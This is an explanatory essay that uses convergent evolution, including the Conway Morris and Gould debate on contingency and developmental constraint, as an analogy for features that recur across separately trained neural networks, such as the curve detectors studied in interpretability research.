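# Convergent evolution as an analogy for features that recur across neural networks

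## Repeated features in organisms and in neural networks

Convergent evolution is the evolution of similar traits in lineages that did not inherit them from a common ancestor. Sharks and dolphins are a standard example. Sharks are fish, while dolphins are mammals whose ancestors walked on land on four legs some fifty million years ago. Both have a body that tapers at each end, a fin on the back and a pair of stiff fins or flippers at the sides, a shape that meets little resistance in water. But a shark beats its tail from side to side, while a dolphin beats its tail up and down, the same way a running mammal flexes its spine.

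Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and AI chatbots, show similar repetition. Engineers let a training procedure determine what a network detects in a picture. The procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network's answers are good. When researchers examine image-recognition networks that different teams trained separately, they keep finding units in the first layer that respond to an edge at one particular angle, and units a few layers later that respond to curves.

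*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares the repetition of features across neural networks to convergent evolution, in which species that "solve similar problems" tend to "find similar solutions". This wording implies that the similarity arises because the problem determines the solution. Biologists disagree about how often this explanation is right for animals, and the question is at least as open for networks.

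### Terms from biology

Natural selection makes heritable variants more common over the generations when they help organisms survive and reproduce. If some of the dolphin's ancestors had slightly more tapered bodies, spent less energy on swimming and so raised more young, later generations would have contained more animals with tapered bodies. Development is the growth of a fertilised egg into an adult. In a dolphin embryo, a bud of tissue on the flank grows into a flipper. Selection can only act on the variants that development produces, so both processes influence which traits appear.

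Homology is similarity that lineages inherited from their common ancestor. The bones in a dolphin's flipper correspond to those in a human arm and a bat's wing because all three animals descend from an ancestor with such a limb. Homoplasy is similarity without that inheritance, like the body outline shared by sharks and dolphins. One trait can be both, as the flippers of dolphins and penguins are homologous as forelimbs, but their paddle shape is homoplasy.

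Biologists further divide homoplasy by how the similar traits develop. In strict convergence, lineages evolve the trait through different developmental mechanisms. Bird wings, for example, grow from forelimbs, while insect wings grow from quite different tissue. In parallelism, lineages evolve the trait through mechanisms inherited from a common ancestor. Several groups of tree frogs, for example, have independently evolved gliding, each by enlarging the webbing on the same inherited foot structure.

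### Terms from machine learning

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness of each pixel and outputs a probability for each possible label, such as "dog" or "wheel". A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is called the neuron's activation.

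A network's architecture is its fixed design, which specifies how many layers it has, which neurons connect to which, and what operations they perform. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the whole picture, followed by three layers in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the previous layer. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The initialization is the set of values they have before training, which are usually random.

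Training a network requires a measure of its error, called the loss. Under one common loss, a network that gives the label "dog" a probability of 10% for a photograph of a dog has a loss of about 2.3, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of about 0.1. Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing which way a small change to each weight would reduce it, shifting all the weights at once by a small step that way, and repeating this many thousands of times. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step.

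A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but often no single neuron does. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore also look for features in directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer.

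Representational similarity is a score for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs internally. To compute it, researchers show both networks the same pictures, record the activations of a layer in each, and measure how well one set of activations maps onto the other. The score depends on what kind of mapping they allow. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) uses three kinds. The strictest only allows reordering the neurons, a looser one also allows rotations and reflections of the activation space, and the loosest allows any linear map.

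The choice between a strict and a looser score can greatly change the result. Suppose one network has a neuron for brightness and another for redness, while a second network has one neuron for their sum and one for their difference. The strict score is mediocre because no neuron in the second network is a copy of one in the first. The looser score is perfect because a rotation (with a reflection) turns one pair into the other. Whether the two networks "learned the same features" therefore depends on which score is meant.

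### The first direct comparison

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether independently trained networks learn the same representations. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, a paper from July 2026, says they were the first to ask this directly, as far as its authors know.

Li and colleagues trained four networks of a slightly modified AlexNet design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks differed only in their random initialization, and between 58.65% and 58.84% of their first guesses were correct. This similar accuracy does not establish that the networks were alike internally. In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), networks with different training histories reached matching accuracy but still disagreed on about 3% of individual examples, and their internal representations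 remained measurably different.

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections leaves the network computing the same function. Neuron 12 in one network therefore need not correspond to neuron 12 in another, so Li and colleagues first had to find out which neurons matched. They ran the whole ImageNet validation set through the networks and calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons in the same layer of two networks. A correlation of 1 means the activations rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

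Their simplest method paired neurons one to one. Many first-layer neurons, including the edge detectors and the detectors for blobs of colour, had partners with correlations close to 1, but for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. The share of neurons in one network without any partner above 0.5 in the other rose from 17% in the first convolutional layer to 37% in the second, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Mutual information, a different measure of dependence, gave much the same pairings, so the lack of good partners is probably not an artefact of using correlation.

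A neuron with no one-to-one match in another network may still represent a feature that the other network has. For example, one network might use six neurons to cover the variety of human faces and another five, so a strict pairing would leave one neuron unmatched. Li and colleagues therefore also tried to predict each neuron's activity in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that forces most of the weights to zero. In the first two layers this worked well with very few neurons, on average 4.7 per prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the three deeper layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the representations there were really different or the fitting procedure had failed to find a good mapping.

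Finally, they sorted the neurons of both networks into clusters that could match several neurons in one network to several in the other. One cluster held four neurons from one network and three from the other, all responding to green objects. Other clusters contained detectors for diagonal edges. In general, small groups of neurons cover the same range of inputs in both networks, but the individual neurons divide up that range differently in each network.

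Some of the differences look accidental. The most active edge detector in the first layer was horizontal in two of the four networks and vertical in the other two. All the networks were trained on the same photographs, but the two most active filters in the first network responded to patches of black or light blue, and no similar filter was among the eight most active in the second or third.

Kapoor and colleagues ran a large modern successor to this experiment on dozens of vision models and some language models. They confirmed that agreement is strongest in early layers and declines with depth, though training raises it well above the level of untrained networks at most depths. In convolutional networks, randomly rotating one network's activations almost always lowered the neuron-by-neuron score, which indicates that individual neurons tend to recur, but in vision transformers, a newer architecture,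 the same rotation made no detectable difference. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that separate runs of a vision transformer share no common set of neuron axes, even though their representations line up well once rotations are allowed. Whether a feature recurs as a neuron thus seems to depend in part on the architecture.

### The universality claim and what hangs on it

In the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, turned the observation into a general hypothesis. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Here, a circuit is a small group of features and the weights that connect them.

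Olah and colleagues' main example was the curve detector. In an early layer of InceptionV1, they found a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Three kinds of evidence support this identification. The neurons respond to artificial drawings of curves but only weakly to straight lines or sharp corners. When a picture is rotated, one neuron stops responding as the next becomes active. And when the researchers set the weights by hand according to their account of how the detection works, the result behaved much like the original. They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, three other image classifiers with different architectures. All four networks also contained a type of neuron that no one had predicted, which responds to fine detail on one side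 and smooth texture on the other and seems to help find the boundaries of objects.

This was thin evidence for universality in general, since it covered a couple of simple visual features, and Olah and colleagues call it "anecdotal". They also pointed out a weakness in the earlier correlation studies. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will be active on many of the same photographs, even though they are different features. Two networks can therefore show high correlations like those Li and colleagues found and still have learned different things. The best remedy Olah and colleagues could suggest was to work out in detail what a feature is in each network and how the weights produce it, which takes far more work than computing a correlation.

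Later counts of single neurons give little support to a strong form of the claim. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of the language model GPT-2, trained from different random starts, across 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Between 1% and 5% of the neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across the copies. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, which fits a more recent result in *Complete or Sparse* (2026) that neurons that track a single concept more cleanly are more likely to have a counterpart in another network. Counting neurons misses features that lie in directions rather than in single neurons, so the networks may share more than these figures show.

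Whether features recur across networks matters in practice, above all for AI safety. Interpretability researchers hope to detect or correct dangerous behaviour by examining a model's internals. The work is slow, with Olah and colleagues reporting thousands of hours spent on individual neurons, and developers replace their models every few months. Olah and colleagues suggest that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" once and consult it for every new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a handful of important models one at a time "and hope they stop changing every year".

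Universality across neural networks may well be only partial. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, distinguishes strong universality from a weak form, in which models share algorithms or recurring patterns of computation but encode them differently. If only the weak form holds, even a complete understanding of one model might not carry over to another.

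Some findings from one model carry over to others. In *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), researchers extracted from one language model a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and used it to modify another. This improved the second model's safety scores, although the strength of the effect varied from model to model. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that directions for steering a model's behaviour, taken from the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, also steer the 8-billion version in most cases. But the Llama models are closely related, so transfer between them is easier than between unrelated models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the transfer of conclusions between model families as an open question, since most research has studied only transformers and so cannot show which findings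 are specific to them.

### Three reasons why a feature might recur

A feature may recur across neural networks because the problem they are solving requires it. Photographs are full of edges, for example, and perhaps any system that recognises objects well has to detect them. If so, we can learn something about the visual world from the feature, and we should expect to find it in systems built quite differently. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris draws a similar conclusion from convergence in animals.

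Features may also recur because of how the networks are built. Convolutional networks all slide small filters across a picture, and that design may steer them towards edge detectors whether or not edge detectors are the best solution. Stephen Jay Gould similarly held that inherited ways of building a body account for much of the repetition in evolution. A safety researcher could rely on finding such a feature in next year's model if it had the same architecture, but would have no grounds to expect it if the architecture changed.

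A feature may also recur simply because it arises easily. When two dice are rolled, a total of seven is more common than a total of two because six combinations produce seven and only one produces two. Similarly, if very many settings of the weights yield an edge detector and very few yield some rival feature, networks trained from random starts will repeatedly develop edge detectors, even if the rival would work as well or better. The repetition would then not be evidence that the edge detector is a good solution.

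The experiment of Li and colleagues cannot show whether the task, the images or the architecture made the features agree, because all four networks shared all three. The timing of the agreement gives a hint. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all of it appears within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), well before accuracy levels off. They infer that it comes mostly from the statistics of the images and the biases of the architecture, and little from the finished solution to the task, though they concede that their scores may miss subtler changes later in training. Even if they are right, this does not separate the effect of the images from that of the architecture, which a claim about the world would require.

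## Convergence as evidence of optimal solutions

Simon Conway Morris is known for studying the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in the Canadian Rockies that preserves sea animals from about 500 million years ago. Gould used the same fossils in *Wonderful Life* (1989) to argue that animal life could easily have turned out very differently. Conway Morris used convergence to argue against this in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998). According to American Scientist's review, *Cambrian Conflict* (1998), he argued that certain structures are the best for certain purposes, so any vertebrate that takes up swimming will evolve in the same direction. Ichthyosaurs, which were reptiles, and whales, which are mammals, both evolved a fish-like body. Conway Morris thought that the demands of the environment and the pathways of development together allow few outcomes. In his view, if the history of life ran again,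 the seas would still hold something like a whale, though perhaps with different mammalian ancestors.

In his later book *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003), Conway Morris extends the argument from fins to humans through intelligence, which he finds in octopuses as well as in vertebrates. This step is weaker than the one about swimming. In a review of *The Deep Structure of Biology*, a collection that Conway Morris edited, Turner and Margenot repeat the philosopher Kim Sterelny's warning that whether two lineages evolved "the same" trait depends on how broadly one defines it. One contributor to the collection defines intelligence as "adaptively variable behavior", which includes plants and perhaps every living thing.

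George McGhee, another palaeontologist, collected many more cases in *Convergent Evolution* (2011), with tables of the lineages that reached each trait. Klimentidis (2012), in *On the Limits of Diversity*, a review of the book, attributes convergence to the finite number of ecological niches on Earth. McGhee also extends the argument to other planets. He imagines a space of all possible forms, in which life on Earth occupies the overlap between the forms that would function and the forms that development on Earth can produce. Development might work differently on another planet, but McGhee thinks similar physics would put similar limits on which forms function. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, quote his prediction that any large, fast swimmers in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa will have streamlined bodies and look very similar to a porpoise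 or a shark. McGhee has also speculated about a "periodic table of life", much as Olah and colleagues later hoped for one of visual features.

### Three premises

Powell and Mariscal find that this view rests on three claims. The first is that certain design problems are pervasive in the history of life. Moving through water is a good candidate, since water resists every body that moves through it. Looking like an ant is a poor one, even though insects and spiders have evolved ant mimicry more than 70 times, because it only helps in a world that contains ants. If ants might easily never have evolved, we can learn little from those cases about what life in general tends to do.

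The second claim, that few solutions work, can fail, as it does for some fish jaws. Wrasses and their relatives push their jaws forward with four linked bones, and Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, explains that many different combinations of bone lengths produce the same movement. Selection for that movement can therefore make two species perform alike without making them look alike. Zelditch (2017), in *Rare ecomorphological convergence on a complex adaptive landscape*, attributes this to the number of ways a body can vary. Convergence becomes less likely as that number grows, unless the function is so demanding that only a few forms perform it well.

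The third claim is that selection can reach those solutions whatever a lineage's ancestry. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* describes the evidence as mixed, because repeated evolution suggests that selection can override history, while a large body of other work finds that history affects adaptation. Losos reports both effects in lizards that evolve to eat plants. Their heads usually change in the same direction, but too little to erase the differences between the groups they came from.

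The kangaroo is a difficult case for the last two claims together. The American Scientist reviewer asks why, if convergence is so powerful, kangaroos became a major part of the Australian fauna when nothing like them became dominant among the placental mammals elsewhere. Perhaps more than one kind of body suits a large grazing mammal, or perhaps ancestry kept the placentals from evolving the kangaroo's. Either way, one of the claims fails for large grazing mammals. It may still hold for other ways of life, so both claims have to be checked case by case.

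### The spindle-shaped body

Water slows a swimmer through friction, which grows with the area of the skin, and by pushing harder on the front of the body than on the back. This pressure difference arises mainly because the flow breaks away from a blunt rear and leaves a wake of swirling, low-pressure water. A long taper keeps the wake small by letting the flow close smoothly behind the body, but stretching a body of a given volume also gives it more skin, and so more friction. Drag is therefore lowest for a shape somewhere between a ball and an eel.

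The relevant quantity is the fineness ratio f, the length of the body divided by its greatest width. If the volume stays fixed, the area of the skin grows roughly as the cube root of f. A standard engineering approximation for smooth, tapered bodies then multiplies the friction by a factor that accounts for the effects of thickness, including the wake. Together they give

drag ∝ f^(1/3) × (1 + 1.5/f^(3/2) + 7/f³).

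The first part rises as the body gets longer and the second falls. Their product is smallest when the body is a little under five times as long as it is wide. A body twice as long as it is wide has 49% more drag than the best one, and a body three times as long has 10% more. The formula describes a rigid body moving steadily well below the surface, but a real swimmer bends, so the exact optimum is not very reliable. The shape of the curve still explains why a fast swimmer should be neither short and round nor very long and thin.

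All three premises seem to hold for streamlined swimmers. Any large animal that swims fast has to deal with drag, blunt bodies create much more of it, and very different lineages have evolved spindle-shaped bodies that reduce it, including squid, which are molluscs and have no backbone.

The physics favours only a loosely defined shape, though. Drag rises slowly as a body becomes longer and thinner than the optimum. A body seven times as long as wide has only 4% more drag than the best one, and a body ten times as long as wide has 12% more. The formula also doesn't cover flippers, back fins or tails. Powell and Mariscal point out that squid resemble sharks and porpoises in very little beyond the spindle shape and the eye. The fuller resemblance, including fins, appears only among vertebrates, where a shared body plan may be responsible. Powell and Mariscal think Gould would happily have conceded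 the spindle shape. McGhee's prediction about Europa is therefore well supported if "very similar" means a tapered outline, but much less so if it means something an observer would take for a porpoise.

### Image-forming eyes

Eyes are a harder test, because an eye has many parts that must fit together. A flat patch of light-sensitive cells can detect the difference between day and night, but it forms no image because light reaches each cell from all directions. An image requires each cell to receive light from only a narrow range of directions. Animals mostly achieve this with one of two designs. A camera eye is a hollow chamber with an opening at the front and a sheet of receptors, the retina, at the back. A compound eye, like a fly's, is a cluster of small units that point in different directions, each usually with its own lens.

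Optics narrows the options within each eye design. In a camera eye without a lens, a small hole gives a sharp but dim image, and a large one gives a bright but blurred image. A lens can make the image both bright and sharp by bringing light from a wide opening to a point. Under water the lens has to do nearly all the focusing, because the eye's front surface bends light very little when there is water on both sides of it. A ball-shaped lens is strong enough, but a ball of uniform material bends light too much near its edge. A ball that is densest in the centre and gradually less dense towards the outside corrects this. Fish, squid and octopuses all have such lenses.

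Compound eyes have a different limit. A lens of width D blurs light of wavelength λ over an angle of about λ/D, and on an eye of radius R, neighbouring lenses point in directions about D/R apart. To see detail as fine as an angle θ, the eye therefore needs lenses about λ/θ wide and a radius of about λ/θ². People with normal sight can make out detail of about a sixtieth of a degree. With green light, a compound eye that sharp in every direction would need a radius of about six metres. Optics therefore nearly rules out compound eyes for an animal with our eyesight, though they can serve a fly very well.

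Image-forming eyes have evolved many times. Powell and Mariscal list camera-type eyes in vertebrates, arthropods, molluscs, cnidarians (the group that includes jellyfish), and even some single-celled organisms. In a much-quoted 1977 estimate, the zoologists Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr counted at least 40 separate origins, and perhaps 65 or more, but they included light-sensing organs of every kind, many of which form no image. Complex eyes have evolved fewer times.

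Two discoveries cast doubt on how separate the origins of eyes were. First, animals as different as mice and flies inherited Pax-6, a gene that helps to start eye growth, from a distant common ancestor. Second, biologists increasingly agree that the ancestor of all bilaterians, the large group that includes vertebrates, insects and molluscs, already had both main types of light-sensitive cell. On some accounts, all such cells go back to a single origin in early cyanobacteria. If shared inheritance steers lineages towards eyes, then the repeated evolution of eyes is evidence about that inheritance and weaker evidence about optics.

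Powell and Mariscal reply that the bilaterian ancestor probably had no complex eye, even if it had the Pax-6 gene and the cells, so its descendants cannot have inherited one. They also argue that Pax-6 does not determine the features that converge. In 1995, Walter Gehring's group in Basel switched on the mouse version of the gene in parts of a fruit fly where eyes do not normally grow, and the fly grew extra compound eyes there. The gene triggers eye development, but other parts of development determine which kind of eye forms. Octopuses and humans have similar camera eyes that develop differently. The human retina grows out of the brain and has its nerve fibres in front of the receptors, whereas the octopus retina grows from the skin and has them behind.

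This reply answers the objection about the gene better than the one about the cells. A lens is useless without something behind it that detects light, and if detection evolved only once, the number of later eyes cannot show how likely that was. Powell and Mariscal concede that this is an open question. A single origin does not prove that light detection was a fluke, since the first success may have prevented a second. But they can defend only the conditional conclusion that once animals have light-sensitive cells, complex eyes are likely to evolve repeatedly. That is still a strong result, and it counts against Gould's view of what would happen if animal evolution ran again.

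### Convergence without selection

A repeated form may not be an adaptation, although the argument so far has assumed that it is. In *Is convergence surprising?*, Stayton simulated evolution without selection. The simulation generated random family trees and let each species' measurements change by random steps along the branches, a process known as Brownian motion. Stayton varied the size and balance of the trees, the number of measurements and how their variation was structured. *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution* attributes to Stayton an early counting method that classes two species as convergent if they are more alike than their ancestors were.

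Stayton compared the results with measurements of real lizard skulls, including those of plant-eating lizards, a known case of convergence. Random change could produce as much convergence as the real skulls showed. A long list of examples is therefore weak evidence by itself. *What does convergent evolution mean?* (2015) draws this conclusion and recommends a null model, an estimate of how much convergence would appear if nothing were driving lineages to become similar.

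The usual reply is that chance rarely matches complex traits. Ingram and Mahler, in *SURFACE*, accept that random walks produce a lot of incidental convergence, but note that this happens especially when there are few traits to match. The probability falls steeply as traits are added. Suppose the ancestors of two lineages differed by some distance, and the difference in each measurement then drifts independently with a standard deviation equal to that distance. The chance that the lineages end up more alike than their ancestors were is 48% with one measurement, 27% with two, 2.4% with five, and about 1 in 9,000 with ten.

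Comparing more pairs, however, makes it more likely that some will be convergent. A hundred species make 4,950 pairs. If every pair behaved like the one above, we would expect about 1,300 convergent pairs with two measurements and fewer than one with ten. So a biologist who searches a large group for any two species that match in a couple of respects will almost certainly find some.

Drift alone almost certainly could not have produced the match between an octopus's eye and a fish's. Stayton's criterion counts two species as convergent even if they have moved only slightly closer together, whereas these eyes share a chamber, a graded lens and a retina at the right distance, and the parts are useful only in combination. The strength of the case against drift depends on the number of independent ways in which two forms could have differed but did not. Lizard skulls are a less clear case because,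 although they can also be measured in many ways, the measurements probably vary together, so a dozen of them may amount to only two or three independent ones.

Ingram and Mahler built their method to test for a surplus over chance. They model the change in a trait X over a short time as

dX = α(θ − X)dt + σdB.

The first term pulls the trait towards an optimum θ at a rate set by α, and the second adds random noise of size σ. When α is zero, the trait follows a random walk like Stayton's. Their program searches for branches of the family tree where the optimum seems to have shifted, then checks whether separate lineages could share one optimum without making the model worse overall. Researchers can run the same search on data simulated without shared optima to see how often it finds them anyway.

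A clear surplus of convergence would make chance an unlikely explanation, but it would not identify the cause. Ingram and Mahler interpret θ as a target of selection and deliberately do not separate strict convergence from parallelism. But Losos notes that lineages with the same developmental biases will also tend to evolve the same way, whether or not selection favors the trait. Similarly, Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement between neural networks rose with training, but this does not establish that the features the networks agree on are optimal.

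### Working well, being best and being inevitable

The claim that a recurring form works well is the easiest to test, and recurrence is only a hint that it is true. Losos recommends checking what the trait does. Several salamanders have evolved webbed feet, and some of them can cling to smooth, wet surfaces, but many webbed species cannot. Biologists can also test selection directly. Guppies in Trinidad are more colourful in streams without predators, so John Endler moved some from pools with predators to pools without them. Their descendants quickly became more colourful, as he had predicted. For a network, the comparable test is to disable a feature and measure how much worse the network performs.

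To show that a form is the best possible, we must compare it with the alternatives, including those that never evolved. Selection favours whatever beats the rivals present at the time, and a lineage improves by modifying the form it already has. The human eye sees very well, but its nerve fibres pass through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot that an octopus does not have. Vertebrates have kept this arrangement for hundreds of millions of years, presumably because no series of small, useful changes would remove it. The spindle shape is one of the few forms we can compare with the alternatives by calculation, and that calculation provides most of the evidence that it is optimal. Its recurrence in sharks, dolphins and squid confirms that the calculation has left out nothing important.

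The claim that a form was bound to appear is about how often it would evolve if history were rerun many times. A list of cases where it evolved can't establish this without a count of the cases where it didn't. Powell and Mariscal concede that, even when starting conditions are similar, lineages that did not converge clearly outnumber those that did. A form could also work extremely well and still be unlikely to evolve, if it required a rare first step. Conway Morris's argument that humans were inevitable depends on the strongest of these claims, but most of his examples support only the weakest.

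Biologists have only one history of life to study, but researchers can retrain a neural network from new random starts as often as their budget allows and record how often a feature fails to appear. Claims that a feature is inevitable are therefore much easier to test for networks than for animals, at least for a fixed architecture and training set.

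## Repetition as a product of shared development

In *Wonderful Life*, Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape to the time of the Burgess Shale, erasing everything that came afterwards, and letting it run again. He expected a very different set of animals, and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again in a million replays. He called this contingency, meaning that an outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise.

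The Burgess Shale contains fossils of some very odd animals, such as *Opabinia*, which had five eyes and a flexible snout with a claw at the end. Gould thought that the Cambrian seas held many more basic body plans than exist today, and that most of them soon died out. As Powell and Mariscal explain, he could find no trait in the survivors, such as greater complexity or larger numbers, that would have let a biologist of the time predict their survival. He therefore treated it as a kind of lottery. If ten designs out of a hundred survive by luck, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of survivors.

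The lottery is less decisive than that figure suggests. Any one design still survives in a tenth of the replays, so a single lottery would not make its descendants very unlikely. Gould's doubt that humans would evolve again requires several such events in a row. He named others, including the survival of the fishes that gave rise to land vertebrates and the extinction of the dinosaurs. Three independent one-in-ten events would reduce the chance to one in a thousand.

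Gould also had to explain why the survivors' body plans lasted. An embryo first lays out its main axis and segments, and later steps add limbs, organs and details. A mutation that alters a late step might lengthen a bone, but one that alters an early step usually disrupts everything that depends on it and kills the embryo. As later steps accumulate, the early ones become harder to change. On this view, animals have evolved for the last half billion years within a few body plans that happened to survive.

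This account predicts a lot of repetition. Descendants of one ancestor have the same parts to modify and the same ways of modifying them, so similar conditions will often produce similar changes. Gould denied only that most of this repetition would still occur with a different body plan. Powell and Mariscal complain that critics such as McGhee have instead refuted the claim that evolution never repeats itself, which Gould almost certainly did not hold.

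Gould also accepted that physical law limits what can evolve, but added that "the channels are so broad relative to the details that fascinate us". Powell and Mariscal object that he never explained why universal limits on form should interest biologists less than the details. They also find it unclear how detailed a repeated form must be before it counts as evidence against his view. A camera eye is probably detailed enough, while "a sense organ" is clearly too vague.

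Palaeontologists have since placed many of the odd Burgess animals on the family tree. They now classify *Opabinia*, for instance, as an early relative of the arthropods. This weakens the evidence that the early seas held dozens of unrelated designs. Powell and Mariscal reply that it does not help Gould's opponents either, because their view that the best designs win also requires a wide range of designs to have competed.

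Conway Morris and Gould debated this in the magazine *Natural History* in 1998, under the title "Showdown on the Burgess Shale". According to a review of *The Crucible of Creation* on Carleton University's palaeontology site, Conway Morris considered contingency inevitable but unremarkable. In the magazine he suggested that life might exist only on Earth, but that something like human intelligence would follow wherever life did begin. Gould drew the opposite conclusion, because simple life appeared early in the Earth's history and human-like intelligence appeared only once, very late.

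They disagreed less about humans than this suggests. Nicholas (2018), in *Inevitable Humans or Improbable Destinies?*, points out that Conway Morris predicts only "something like ourselves" and accepts that *Homo sapiens* itself would not evolve again. They disagreed mainly about why forms recur, and the answer depends on how much development contributes.

### What development can produce

No vertebrate has six legs, perhaps because vertebrate embryos cannot grow a third pair, or perhaps because six-legged vertebrates would die out. In *Two Concepts of Constraint* (1994), the philosopher Ron Amundson distinguished limits on what development can produce from limits on what survives. A developmental constraint is a limit or bias on which variants an organism's development can produce, whatever selection favours. Researchers cannot identify the kind of limit by surveying adult animals, because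 the same forms would be missing in either case. They have to look at what embryos produce before selection acts on it.

Frogs that have evolved fewer toes have usually lost or reduced the first, on the inner side of the foot, while salamanders have usually lost the fifth, on the outer side. In 1985, Pere Alberch and Emily Gale tested whether this difference could come from how the limbs develop rather than from which toes each animal needs. They treated the limb buds of African clawed frogs and axolotls, a kind of salamander, with colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing. The treated limbs were smaller and often had fewer toes. The frogs tended to lose inner toes and the axolotls outer ones, as in evolution.

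The two groups form their toes in a different order, and the toes that disappeared were the ones that normally form last. A limb bud with too few cells apparently runs out before it can make them. Selection did not determine which toes were lost, since the drug acted on single embryos. The experiment does not establish why some wild species lost toes, and selection may well have favoured smaller feet or bodies. But the order in which toes form is a good explanation of why separate lineages of salamanders keep losing the same toe.

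Several lineages of lungless salamanders have independently evolved four-toed hind feet. Many of these salamanders are tiny, and salamander cells are unusually large, so their limb buds contain few cells. David Wake argued in *Homoplasy* (1991) that four toes may be a by-product of this shortage of cells, with no advantage of their own. A biologist who had only the list of four-toed species might conclude that four is the best number of toes for a small salamander, even if selection had never acted on the number.

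Selection and development can also work together, as they seem to have in sticklebacks. Marine threespine sticklebacks have a pair of pelvic spines that make them hard for larger fish to swallow. After the last ice age, sticklebacks colonised thousands of new lakes, and in many of them the fish lost the spines and most of the pelvis. The loss was probably useful where predatory fish were rare, because growing spines takes calcium and gives predatory insects something to hold.

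In 2004, Michael Shapiro and colleagues crossed sticklebacks with and without a pelvis and traced most of the difference to the region around the gene Pitx1. The Pitx1 protein was unchanged, but the gene was no longer active where the pelvis should form. Pitx1 is also needed elsewhere in the body, so a broken protein would seriously harm the fish, while losing only the stretch of DNA that switches the gene on in the pelvis affects little else. Later research found that several lake populations had lost this switch through different deletions. When researchers put the switch and a working copy of the gene into fish from a population without a pelvis, the fish developed one.

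The conditions in the lakes explain why losing the spines was useful, and the inherited layout of one gene explains why so many populations lost them in the same way. The same gene may be involved in more distant relatives. In 2006, Shapiro and colleagues crossed two sticklebacks that lacked a pelvis, a threespine and a ninespine, which belong to different genera. The offspring's pelvises were severely reduced too. If different genes had been responsible, each parent should have supplied a working copy of what the other lacked.

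Gould's own example, in *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002), was that several groups of crustaceans independently evolved maxillipeds, small limbs that push food towards the mouth, from their front walking legs. Hox genes give each segment of an embryo its identity. In 1997, Michalis Averof and Nipam Patel found that certain Hox genes are active in segments with ordinary legs but inactive in segments with maxillipeds. When other researchers later reduced the activity of one of these genes, Ubx, in the small crustacean *Parhyale*, legs grew into something like maxillipeds. The ancestor of these groups already had a system that could turn one kind of limb into another, and selection acted on it repeatedly.

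These cases are strong evidence that inherited development causes some of the repetition. They are weaker evidence for the other half of Gould's thesis, that the development could easily have been different. A system that assigns identities to segments may be one of the few practical ways to build a complex animal, and if so, maxillipeds might appear in many replays of evolution. Experiments on living crustaceans cannot settle this, because all of them inherited the system.

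### Parallelism and strict convergence

The sticklebacks are a case of parallelism, since the separate populations lost their spines through developmental mechanisms they had all inherited. Gould relied on the distinction between parallelism and strict convergence because only strict convergence tests whether a form would recur in animals that develop differently.

Suppose an inherited mechanism makes a trait evolve in nine out of ten lineages that move into caves. A biologist who studies twenty such lineages will find the trait in about eighteen. This number would be the same whether cave animals with a different mechanism always evolved the trait or never did. The eighteen cases are good evidence about how animals with this mechanism evolve in caves, but only one test of whether caves produce the trait in animals generally.

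Powell and Mariscal use the term "Gouldian repetition" for cases in which selection acts on inherited development that could easily have been otherwise. They think a few repetitions with independent development are better evidence against Gould than many that share their development. Red, trumpet-shaped flowers with plenty of nectar, adapted to hummingbirds, have evolved nearly 20 times, but only among fairly close relatives. Live birth has evolved more than twice as often, in much more distantly related lineages and through very different mechanisms. Insects have evolved ears with a vibrating membrane more than 20 times. Vertebrates have a similar ear that develops quite differently, so it adds more evidence against Gould than another insect ear would.

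Evolutionary distance is only a rough guide to whether development is independent. Jeff Arendt and David Reznick argued in 2007 that the same gene sometimes produces a similar trait in distant species, while different genes produce it in close relatives. Rock pocket mice, for example, have evolved dark fur on several fields of black lava in the American Southwest. Mutations in the pigment gene Mc1r explain the colour in one population but not in others, yet Mc1r also affects colour in birds and reptiles. Arendt and Reznick proposed calling all such similarity convergence. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) follow them in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, because they find the line between parallelism and convergence often unclear in practice. *What is parallelism?* reviews four criteria for drawing the line and finds problems with all of them.

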